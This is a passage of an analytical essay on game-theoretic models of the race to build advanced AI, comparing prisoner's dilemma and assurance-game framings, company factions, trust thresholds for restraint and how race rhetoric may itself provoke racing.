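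The country that gets there first receives a payoff *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for catastrophes such as new weapons, loss of control over the AI, or war.

Suppose the other country is going at the baseline pace. By accelerating, I raise my chance of being first from a half to 1 − *x*, and the improvement is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to me. I also bring the cost *c* on both of us. Abraham and colleagues therefore get a prisoner's dilemma if

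(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and, if the inequality runs the other way, a coordination game with the same order of outcomes as the assurance game. With invented values of 100 for coming first, 20 for coming second and 0.3 for *x*, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table gives my expected payoff for a shared cost below that figure and for one above it.

| Outcome | Shared cost 10 | Shared cost 25 |
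| --- | --- | --- |
| I accelerate, the other stays at baseline | 66 | 51 |
| Both stay at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |
| I stay at baseline, the other accelerates | 34 | 19 |

In the first column I should accelerate whatever the other country does, although we would both prefer 60 to 50. In the second I should stay at baseline as long as the other country does. The RAND report finds a prisoner's dilemma only under a fairly demanding condition, although its title suggests that AGI simply is one. Even if accelerating made victory almost certain, so that *x* was close to zero, the difference between first and second place would have to be more than twice the shared cost. Katzke and Futerman's claim that superintelligence is a trust dilemma implies that it isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because they expect a race to bring grave risks of war, of losing control, and of undermining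 liberal democracy. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), likewise finds that adding risks that accumulate along the way could create conditions for cooperation.

In both columns, a country should accelerate if its rival does. This follows from the assumption that the first country to accelerate creates all of the danger *c*, so the second adds none and might as well improve its chances. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that others could change. If two reckless projects made catastrophe much more likely than one did, staying careful might be better even when the rival accelerates. The model also contains no outcome in which neither side builds AGI, because even the baseline country is trying to build it, only more carefully. The British memorandum on the Seistan railway likewise left out the possibility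 that neither side would build.

A second version of the model comes closer to the defenders' point about markets. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn returns from ordinary progress. Abraham and colleagues show that the baseline pace is easier to sustain if it earns a country more in the meantime than accelerating on its own would, especially if AGI is probably some way off. By the same formula, if accelerating earns more in the meantime, a distant AGI makes restraint harder, because the everyday profits from speed outweigh the shared danger at the end. The latter case seems closer to the position of a company with imitators four months behind it, which can have an incentive to race without believing in AGI at all.

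The countries can sometimes avoid a race by agreeing that if either accelerates, both will do so permanently. This works only if mutual restraint benefits each side more in the meantime than mutual acceleration, AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and each side can see what the other is doing. The defenders are right that the countries would have to create these conditions and couldn't do so by changing a word.

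### Competition without a finish line

Supermarkets have undercut one another for generations without any of them winning. Even harsh competition of that kind would not justify dropping safeguards to come first. A company that holds back for six months may lose everything if there is a finish line, but if there isn't, it loses customers, some of whom it may win back.

The record so far looks more like the supermarkets. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, writes that if the best model's edge over the others really has shrunk from 26% to 6%, the market is no longer winner-take-all. Aschenbrenner's example of Google points the same way. He uses it to warn against counting China out, but it also shows that a company can start late, look beaten, and be back in contention within eighteen months. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*,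 goes further and treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national strategy, which fits a competition that lasts decades, where repeated accidents would set a country back.

Defenders can reply that a race can have a finish line even if the lead keeps changing. On Aschenbrenner's account, changes in the lead so far tell us little, because leads will start to compound only when AI systems can do AI research themselves. That could be true, but it is a forecast, so it goes beyond the claim that the word "race" only names what everyone can see, which is companies competing for customers. The finish line comes from a theory about what AI will do next, and critics such as Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare about *Situational Awareness*, thought the assumptions behind its claims of imminent AGI needed much more scrutiny.

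### Rivalry that earlier talk may have built

Defenders of this view treat markets, capital and state rivalry as existing before anyone describes them. This is doubtful for capital, because investors pay for data centres years before the revenue arrives and so have to act on somebody's account of the future. Aschenbrenner published an essay about the race to AGI and founded an investment firm focused on AGI. This isn't improper, but it shows how a belief about a race can lead to investment that depends on a race. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his account does more to raise the chance of a dangerous world than to describe one.

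Talk of a race also influences staff inside companies. Abraham and colleagues give the example of Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, who in 2025 pressed its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks, saying this was necessary to win the AGI race. Google already had commercial reasons to hurry, but it is less clear that its engineers would have worked such long hours for the sake of market share.

The defenders have a good reply, which is that this argument comes too late. Even if everyone agreed that the race frame was a mistake, the data centres would still exist, investors would still want their returns, and a company that gave up the frame would face the same competitors on the same terms. Talk of AI also can't explain all of the rivalry between states. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the AGI race will intensify as part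 of a broader strategic competition between the United States and China, and the two governments had many disputes before either took much interest in AI.

This reply is strong for money already spent and weaker for money still to come. The family must pay its mortgage whatever it now believes, but nobody has yet committed to paying for the data centres of 2029. Investors will decide whether to fund those based on what they then expect AI to be worth and what they think others will do, so what people tell them still matters.

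## The case that race models misdescribe the players and the stakes

RAND's model of two countries that each choose a pace belongs to a line of work that began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report that modelled several teams competing to build the first AI. A journal published the report in 2016, and later modellers still build on it. Critics of such models mostly accept the algebra, but they object that companies and governments don't behave like the teams and that nobody knows the payoffs the teams are trying to maximise.

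### How the teams race

Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's level of safety.

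A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. Its payoff from a rival's working AI depends on how strongly it prefers its own victory. The example below uses the most hostile setting, in which a rival's success is worth 0, the same as a disaster. The maximum µ represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 50, a team that drops all its precautions gains only one point in a contest where scores differ by dozens, so it has little reason to drop them.

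Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know, for example in a race between two teams with µ equal to 2.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both take every precaution. Suppose one team considers cutting its safety by one percentage point. That would raise its chance of winning by half a point. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it would now run an extra one-point risk of disaster, which cancels the half-point gain. The team gains nothing by cutting safety, so the risk of disaster stays at zero.

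If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team has reason to take fewer precautions, because it will probably lose otherwise. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 takes a fifth of the possible precautions, and one with 1.8 takes nine tenths. The more capable team always wins, but when neither team is very capable, the winner has taken few precautions. The overall risk of disaster is one in three.

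If each team knows both capabilities, the weaker one abandons precautions altogether, and the stronger one takes only as many as its lead allows. A team with a capability of 1.8 that faces a rival with 1.5 takes three tenths of the precautions, compared with nine tenths if it didn't know its rival's capability. The overall risk rises to about 42%.

Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case in which people would be better off not knowing something true. They didn't think complete ignorance was far-fetched, because AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Of the other two cases, public knowledge can become safer than private knowledge if the teams care less about losing and skill matters little.

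To get these results, Armstrong and colleagues assume a good deal about who is racing and what they know:

- Each team is a single decision-maker that maximises its expected payoff and expects the others to do the same.
- A team can set its precautions exactly, and knows what risk of disaster follows from them.
- All the teams agree on what winning is, and only one of them can win.
- They regard a disaster as equally bad, and they dislike one another's success equally.
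- Somebody always builds the AI.

These models also let every team choose total safety, at which its AI is certain to work. Real laboratories may not have that option, because people may not yet know how to build a safe superintelligence.

Opponents of racing often make similar assumptions. Katzke and Futerman say they assume, without arguing for it, that states are rational and well informed. They want to show that racing is a mistake even on the racers' own premises, so their argument can't show that those premises are true.

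### Who OpenAI and America are

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison argued against treating a government as one mind. He thought most analysts explained a state's action by asking what goal a sensible person would have had in taking it. One of his alternatives, *bureaucratic politics*, explains the action as the result of bargaining among department heads who have different aims and powers. The result may be nobody's first choice. The American blockade of Cuba in 1962 followed days of argument among President Kennedy's advisers, several of whom wanted an air strike. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, which helped the blockade's supporters.

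On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, rather than to investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he had voted for the dismissal as a director a few days earlier. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

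Anyone modeling OpenAI as one player that weekend would have had to choose whose payoffs to use. The staff were due to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion, so its collapse was close to the worst outcome for them. Helen Toner, one of the directors, had reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

But the crisis is weaker evidence about racing than it looks. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The aftermath also fits the single-player model fairly well. OpenAI went back to competing with Google and Anthropic, so the assumption that it acts as a single firm that wants to win failed for the five days of the crisis but has held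 for most of the time since.

The episode matters more for promises between laboratories. Suppose Altman had promised a rival on the Thursday that OpenAI would hold back if the rival did. By Friday evening, he would have had no power to keep that promise. If the directors had made the same promise on the Saturday, most of them would have lost the power to keep it by the middle of the following week.

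The US government is similarly divided over selling AI chips to China, though both camps say they want America to win. Some officials and members of Congress want to deny China advanced chips, because computing power is the AI input China finds hardest to replace. Others want to sell it somewhat weaker chips, so that Chinese developers keep relying on American technology and Chinese chipmakers lose customers.

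The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China in October 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. The administration relented in July, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. In August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue, and in December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the government received 25%.

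A modeller could still explain the chip decisions as the choices of a single player. The two governments were negotiating over trade for much of 2025, and a unitary America might have been using chips as leverage. The general weakness of such explanations is that some set of preferences will nearly always fit the facts once they are known. With Allison's account, observers can at least look for the next change in who influences the president. But this takes far more information than outsiders usually have, and nobody has published minutes of the chip decisions.

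Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objects to the same habit in ordinary conversation. People say that if "we" slow down, the other side will win, and by "we" they may mean the United States, people who work on AI safety, or themselves and their readers. Even if that group has no good move, another might. Suppose the United States would gladly limit AI and holds off only because it fears that China would go ahead. China would then be very well placed to reduce the danger, because it could propose that both slow down and expect America to agree. Someone who considers only America's options will probably miss this.

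### A company with three factions

An invented example shows when factions change the result. A company works at a careful pace and can change pace only if every faction with a veto agrees. The table shows what each faction would gain or lose if the company accelerated.

| Gain from accelerating | If the rival stays careful | If the rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | +6 | +9 |
| Product staff | +2 | +4 |
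| Safety board | −3 | +1 |
| The company as one player | +5 | +14 |

A modeller who adds up the columns will conclude that the company gains by accelerating no matter what its rival does, and will predict that it races. The prediction is right if the investors and the product staff are the only ones with vetoes, because both gain in either column.

If the safety board also has a veto, the prediction holds only when the rival is already accelerating. When the rival is careful, the company stays careful too. It therefore behaves like a player in an assurance game, even though its combined payoff is higher if it races, whatever the rival does.

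The investors might get the board's consent by funding safety research. If they gave up 4 to fund research that the board valued at 4, the investors and the staff would each be 2 ahead, and the board would be 1 ahead. The company would then accelerate, as the single-player model predicts. But a board that thinks speed might kill everybody won't consent for any research budget, unless the research would prevent that.

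A veto also makes it harder to change whatever the company is already doing. Once the company has accelerated, returning to the careful pace would lower the investors' payoff by 6, so they block it, and the safety board can't use its own veto to force the return. Two companies with identical factions and payoffs can therefore behave in opposite ways because one of them sped up last year. A single player would choose whichever pace had the higher payoff now.

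The people with formal veto power are not always the ones who can block a decision. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive. Employees had no legal say, but they could leave, which would have left the board with little of the company to govern.

Defenders of the single-player model can reasonably reply that competition weeds out divided companies. Companies where cautious factions keep their vetoes may lose customers and engineers to bolder ones, and those left at the frontier will increasingly resemble the single-minded teams in the model. This is plausible for start-ups but much less so for governments, which competition can't easily eliminate.

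### What counts as winning

Even a company with one owner and no factions would need to know what counts as winning. The dispute over chip sales is partly about this. Selling good chips to a rival is a setback if winning means having the best models, but a small gain if it means that the world runs on American hardware. oiip's analysis finds a similar confusion among smaller countries. Most of them aim to build frontier models, a contest they cannot win, even though they can get AI that is good enough for their strategic purposes without doing so.

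The likelihood and severity of a catastrophe are even harder to estimate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how much states' choices can depend on these estimates. In its model, a leading state and a lagging one each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Both pause if they think losing control of it would be harmful enough, and both race if they think the harm would be small. In between, each may be willing to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it. The outcome also depends on the size of the lead, the size of the winner's advantage, and how sure the states are that superintelligence is possible.

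Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on forecasts and surveys. They put median forecasts of human extinction at around 5%, but surveys covering more than 2,700 researchers found that between 38% and 51.4% of them saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. An earlier survey gave a 31% risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. They acknowledge considerable uncertainty in these studies. The 15% is therefore their own judgement based on other people's, and there may be no better way to choose a figure.

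A simpler calculation shows how sensitive the result is to the estimated risk of catastrophe. Suppose a state that races is certain to win unless a catastrophe occurs. At a 15% risk, racing stops being worthwhile once a catastrophe is about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. At a 5% risk, the threshold rises to 19 times. A government that trusts the lower estimate could therefore race in good conscience where one that trusts the higher estimate would stop, and neither can check whether its estimate is right.

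Roussel and colleagues point out that players act on the risk they perceive, and they think perceived risk is rising. Their evidence includes opinion polls and open letters from researchers. In one 2023 poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. The polls may well be right about the public, but the player in the model is the state, and whether a worried public can change what the state does again depends on factions.

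The order of the payoffs here depends on the numbers, because racing alone ranks above joint restraint at one estimate of the risk and below it at another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say in *Against racing to AGI* that readers should not put much weight on the numbers in their tables beyond the ordering. That is sensible when the order is clear, but in this case the size of the payoffs matters too.

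Correcting a model's payoffs doesn't always strengthen the case for restraint. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security uses for AI chips with built-in controls, includes a model in which states consider defeat by a rival no better than nuclear war or an AI takeover. The study calls this assumption simplistic, since a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by machines, and says a more realistic value could make defecting somewhat more tempting, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the same correction makes the race safer, because teams that are less averse to losing cut fewer corners on safety. The results probably differ because those teams have no choice about racing, whereas for states that can choose, fear of losing is also a reason not to start.

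### Racing where speed doesn't pay

In a 2022 essay, Katja Grace uses three simple games to argue that racing may not be in the racers' own interests. In the *arms race*, building weapons reduces a player's payoff by one, and a player with more weapons than the other takes everything the other has, which is worth ten. In the *suicide race*, if anyone builds, both players lose everything. In the *safety-or-suicide race*, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply. The table gives one player's payoff in each game.

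| Outcome | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I build, the other doesn't | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| The other builds, I don't | −10 | −10 | −10 |

In the arms race I should build whatever the other player does. In the suicide race I should never build, even if the other player does, because −10 is better than −11. In the safety-or-suicide race I should do what the other player does. Grace says she made up the numbers, and human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of some research. But the players and their moves are the same in all three games, so someone who saw the players hurrying could not tell which game they were in.

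She also built a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one case the danger looks modest, with an AGI that doesn't share human aims having a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking the world into a mediocre state. My opponent is racing flat out and would make somewhat worse use of success than I would. If I put everything into safety, my chance of coming first falls from 50% to zero. Safety is still my better choice in the spreadsheet, though most people would probably say I should race. Half the benefit of my safety work reaches my opponent, and a fairly safe AGI in his hands is better for me than an unsafe one in mine.

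That answer depends heavily on whether the opponent uses the player's research. Grace says friends have raised this with her, along with the worry that a rival might have worse values or be more foolish about implementing good ones. She thinks her models are probably not very good, but better than the intuitions people otherwise rely on. She claims that it isn't obvious whether going faster is wise, and a model can support that claim just by giving different answers under different plausible assumptions.

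In a 2023 article for Time, Grace pointed out that the winner of this race might be the AI. She compared the developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one of them thinks that someone else might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully himself.

Grace's April 2026 essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race*, is about why people find it hard to accept the claim that AI development is not a race, when the developers are moving fast and say they are racing. She asks readers to imagine several cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and the other cities' hurry is no evidence either way. She thinks it matters whether AI development is a race because people who say they must win use that claim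 to justify imposing large risks on others and not trying to persuade their rivals to stop.

One reader replied that the Trojan horse comparison gets AI wrong because a Trojan horse destroys only the city that lets it in, whereas a rival's uncontrolled AI would ruin everyone, including those who had left their own outside. The reader proposed changing the comparison so that all the competitors live in one city and drag their horses to different districts.

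This correction is fair, but it doesn't settle whether I should bring in a horse of my own. Suppose each horse has a 20% chance of containing soldiers who would sack the whole city. If the horses' contents are independent, a second horse raises the danger from 20% to 36%, and I may do better to leave mine outside. If the same people built all the horses and put the same thing in each, a second horse adds no danger, as in the RAND model, and I may as well bring mine in.

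Another reader listed four outcomes, depending on whether a player or a rival builds superintelligence first and whether it does what its builders want. If it doesn't, everybody is at its mercy, and if it does, the loser is at the winner's mercy. The reader concluded that a rational player must either compete as hard as possible or find a way to stop the game. The list doesn't quite support competing hard, however, because speed can also make the system less likely to do what anyone wants. Since 2022, Grace has been urging people to consider stopping the game, so the remaining disagreement is about whether that can be done.

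The comments on the essay also question who the players are. Nearly everyone on Earth will not build a superintelligence in any of the four outcomes, and none of those outcomes looks good for them. Grace's *Time* article made a milder version of this point. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may hardly matter to most people, but it matters to the researchers and investors who hope for fame and money, and talk of an arms race encourages them to think they have to pursue those things. A model could be entirely right about the racers' incentives without giving everyone else a reason to support them.

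### What the modellers reply

Modellers know their models leave things out. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues listed several refinements, including vague information about capabilities, different degrees of hostility between teams, and uncertainty about how safe each project is. They judged that the simple version was enough to give useful insights. They have a point, because it would be hard to notice that knowledge can be dangerous in a model that also included boards, investors and commerce secretaries. A critic who objects to an omission should explain how including the missing factor would change the answer.

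The model by Armstrong and colleagues left out luck, which turned out to matter. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier set-up but let the weaker performer sometimes win. How often it wins depends on what they call *decisiveness*. If two states' scores differ by 0.1, the stronger one wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which even the smallest lead guarantees a win.

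At that end, where luck matters little, and with strong hostility between the states, Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that public knowledge of capabilities is usually more dangerous than private knowledge. With more luck, the ranking reverses. States that find they are nearly level still cut corners, but less, because they gain less by it, and states that find they are far behind stop gambling. In one of their simulations, the ranking reversed at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. The earlier model's most surprising result therefore depended partly on leaving out luck. This supports the critics, although it took another model to show it.

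Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of hidden capabilities with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would feel too far behind to compete. The Americans couldn't check, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was well ahead, so the United States built as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles to its own 40. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are not a test of it, but Khrushchev's boast is a good example of talk that provoked the effort it was meant to discourage.

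Beliefs about how decisive the race is could have a similar effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress may add to the danger if it is unfounded, since states cut more corners when they think a small lead will decide the outcome. In their model, both states know how decisive the race is. They suggest studying states that don't, because a state might cut corners merely from believing that its rival thinks the race is decisive. An American official who doubted that the race was decisive could still have reason to hurry if he thought Beijing believed it was.

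Their model still treats each state as a single player. A newer model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), treats companies the same way, but its companies have doubts about each other. The paper starts from remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In the model, two firms advance their technology until they decide to stop for good, and further progress risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that their rival is rational, neither goes beyond the point where the extra profit no longer justifies the risk.

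If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, because neither expects the other to notice its restraint in time. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. Faster detection can make things worse for a while, because it tempts each firm to wait until it sees the other stop.

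Fudenberg and Koh still assume that both firms know how the danger grows, so they don't address the dispute over the stakes. But by including suspicious firms, they partly answer the objection about factions. Even a rational rival can look as if it will never stop. If a laboratory's investors and employees can overturn its board in five days, its competitors have reason to doubt even a sincere promise to stop from its chief executive.

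## When expecting a race can cause one

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race because they distrust each other, but distrust matters only if at least one firm would otherwise have held back. If AI development is a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once, none of them would hold back, and defenders of the race frame are right that expectations make no difference. If they face it repeatedly, as in the second version of RAND's model, each player also has to guess how the other will respond later. For critics of the race frame to be right, AI development must be an assurance game, in which each player would hold back if it expected the other to, or the frame must change something besides expectations.

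### The crossover

A simple model posted online in 2026 gives the exact condition under which expecting a race can cause one. Two countries each decide, once and at the same time, whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. If neither builds it, both get 0. If one does, its system may cause a catastrophe, in which case each country gets −9. Otherwise, the builder gets 1 and the other country gets −1. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system affects the payoffs.

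Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe, *W* the value of winning and *D* the value of a catastrophe. A country that races while its rival holds back can expect

(1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*

compared with 0 if it holds back as well. The two are equal when

*p* = *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

where |*D*| is the size of the catastrophe without its minus sign. Here that is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Below 10%, racing alone is better than joint restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10%, it is an assurance game. If the rival races, a country should race too, as in RAND's model.

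By this formula, a 1% risk of catastrophe is enough for governments to keep to a treaty if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as victory is good. One objection to a treaty is that governments would keep to it only if they put the risk well above 50%, but the formula supports this only if a catastrophe is no worse than victory is good.

The table gives one country's expected payoff at a risk on either side of the crossover.

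| Outcome | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It holds back, the rival races | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5%, the country gains 0.5 by racing if the rival holds back and 0.95 if the rival races, so it should race whatever it believes about the rival. At 20%, it loses 1 by racing if the rival holds back and gains 0.8 if the rival races, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to race.

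### How much trust restraint needs

The posted model ends at the crossover, and the trust thresholds below come from further arithmetic on its invented payoffs. Let *q* be how likely the country thinks it is that its rival will hold back. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, holding back is better when the expected loss from racing needlessly, 1 × *q*, exceeds the expected gain from not being left behind, 0.8 × (1 − *q*). That happens when *q* is above 0.8/1.8, or about 44%.

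The trust a country needs in its rival falls quickly as the risk of catastrophe grows. Just above the crossover, a country would need to be almost certain that its rival will hold back. The trust needed is 81% at a 12% risk, 63% at 15%, and 26% at 30%.

Suppose, at the 20% risk, each of two countries thinks there is a 60% chance the other will hold back. Both hold back and get 0. Then officials in one country start describing a race, and officials in the other hear them. If both countries lower their estimate to 40%, both race and each can expect −1.8. This meets all three conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy because neither country was racing, the belief changed what they did, and their conduct made the belief true.

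A drop in trust starts a race only if it crosses the threshold. If trust drops from 90% to 60%, both countries still hold back. At 30% they are already racing, so a further drop to 5% doesn't start a race. Years of race talk could therefore have no visible effect before one more speech started a race, so the claim that such talk can cause a race is hard to test by looking for a response to each speech.

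The payoffs also suggest that race talk is easier to believe than promises of restraint. At the 20% risk, a country that secretly plans to race still does better if its rival holds back, getting −1 rather than −1.8. So a country has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans, and a careful rival will discount the promise. A country that plans to hold back has no such reason to say it is racing, because its rival would then race and leave it with −2.6. In practice, leaders also speak to voters and investors, so a foreign government may still dismiss race talk as salesmanship.

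### When words change the payoffs

Besides predicting what the rival will do, people who call AI development a race usually describe how terrible it would be to lose and how much the winner would gain. These two claims can change how a government values the outcomes, and their effects differ.

The more a government fears losing, the more confident it must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. If it comes to value defeat at −3 instead of −1, with the risk of catastrophe still at 20%, it needs to think its rival 62% likely to hold back, up from 44%. If it considers defeat as bad as catastrophe, at −9, it needs 80%. Fear can make restraint very fragile, but it can't turn this game into a prisoner's dilemma. The crossover formula doesn't contain the value of losing, so a government that was sure its rival would hold back would still hold back too.

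Raising the value of victory can make racing the best choice whatever a side believes about its rival. If winning is worth 3 and losing is again worth −1, the crossover moves from 10% to 25%, so a 20% risk now falls below it. In this model, a speech that promises mastery of the world is therefore more dangerous than one that warns of subjugation.

The speech does not have to convince both sides, either. Suppose only one government comes to value winning at 3, while the other keeps its old payoffs but knows that its rival's have changed. The second government will then expect its rival to race, and its best reply is to race too. An American speech meant only for Congress could have this effect in Beijing if the Chinese government thought Congress believed it.

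How bad losing the race is compared with catastrophe depends on the values of whoever is judging. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at an enemy's mercy as no better than human extinction. They contrast this with the view of the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity with an atomic test. A government that shared Compton's view would need far less trust in its rivals to hold back from racing.

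Unlike promises of victory, warnings about catastrophe discourage racing. Persuading a government that the risk is 20% rather than 5% turns its prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which it prefers to hold back if its rival does too. This alone doesn't stop the race, because the government must also think its rival is likely enough to hold back, and a rival that still puts the risk at 5% won't.

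### When a second project adds danger

All these results assume that the loser's system doesn't affect the risk. If the two systems' risks are independent instead, as with the two Trojan horses, two 20% risks combine to 36%, and each country can expect −3.24 when both race. Holding back while the rival races gives a better result, −2.6. A country should then hold back whatever it expects its rival to do, and race talk again doesn't affect its choice, at least not by changing its expectations.

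If the projects' risks are independent, an assurance game exists only when each project's risk is between 10% and about 11%. Below that range both countries race, and above it both hold back. Real projects would probably share some flaws because they use similar methods, so the danger added by a second project should fall between zero and the amount that full independence implies. At the 20% risk, the situation remains an assurance game unless a second project would raise the total danger above about 29%, in which case both countries hold back.

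Expectations can start a race only if governments are worried enough to prefer joint restraint but not so worried that they would stop alone. This is awkward for critics who believe both that superintelligence is extremely dangerous and that talk makes governments race, because governments that saw the danger as extreme would stop alone. Critics can answer that governments don't know the payoffs and may never have considered whether a second project adds danger. That answer is reasonable, but it attributes the race to governments' confusion rather than to an assurance game.

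### Trust in two published models

Roussel and colleagues get a similar pattern from different assumptions. They describe a pause as a temporary halt, but in their equations a state that pauses merely takes full precautions and can still win. If two equally capable states both pause, each has an even chance of winning. If one races, the other's chance falls to 18% in their main case, where a small advantage matters a lot and the winner takes everything. Racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe.

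Roussel and colleagues measure the harm of a catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe victory, with a safe defeat counting as zero. Under the formulas in their appendix, equal states in the main case both race if the harm is less than about 1.6 victories, and both pause if it is more than about 8.9. Between those figures, in what they call the world of "Trust", the states are in an assurance game, and their expectations decide the outcome.

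The range shrinks when one state is ahead. If the leader would win 73% of the time at equal pace, the range runs only from about 2.8 to 4.3. The laggard needs a stronger fear of catastrophe before it will give up its gamble, while the leader is willing to pause alone at a lower cost. More luck in the contest also shrinks it. With twice as much randomness and equal states, it runs from about 0.8 to 2.2. (Roussel and colleagues interpret the randomness as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations it works like the luck in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.)

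Expectations therefore matter over the widest range when the states are evenly matched and a small advantage decides the contest. People who urge a race tend to describe the contest this way. If they persuade both governments that it is close and that a lead of a few months could settle it, they may create the conditions in which each government's expectations of the other matter most.

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know the cost of catastrophe, and leave differing beliefs about it to later work. But they argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because the *perceived* cost is rising. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI based on the paper, says that the model doesn't predict a pause, and that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to bring more benefits than costs. If so, telling each government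 that the other is peaceful would achieve little until both changed their minds about the danger.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each country if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. On these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They conclude that treaty inspections could work even if they were far from perfect, because each side would need only a little confidence that the other was holding back. Satellites could also spot the enormous data centres that racing would require, without revealing many military secrets.

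In another example from the same paper, holding back requires much more trust. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. If the United States cares only about survival, it will therefore build, even though it thinks China is 80% likely not to. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build.

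The 11% and 90% figures differ mainly because the two calculations count different dangers. In the example, the only danger of building is losing control. The payoffs of 10 and 1 also reflect the dangers of war and of losing democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman have good arguments for both, but a government that doesn't believe them will demand far more trust. Whether officials find those dangers as vivid as a Chinese victory depends partly on what people tell them.

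Katzke and Futerman also think that two governments that recognised each other as rational could trust an agreement, since neither would have a reason to break it. But recognising each other as rational doesn't seem to be enough, because a government can know that its rival is rational without knowing which of the assurance game's two stable outcomes the rival expects.

### The name of the game

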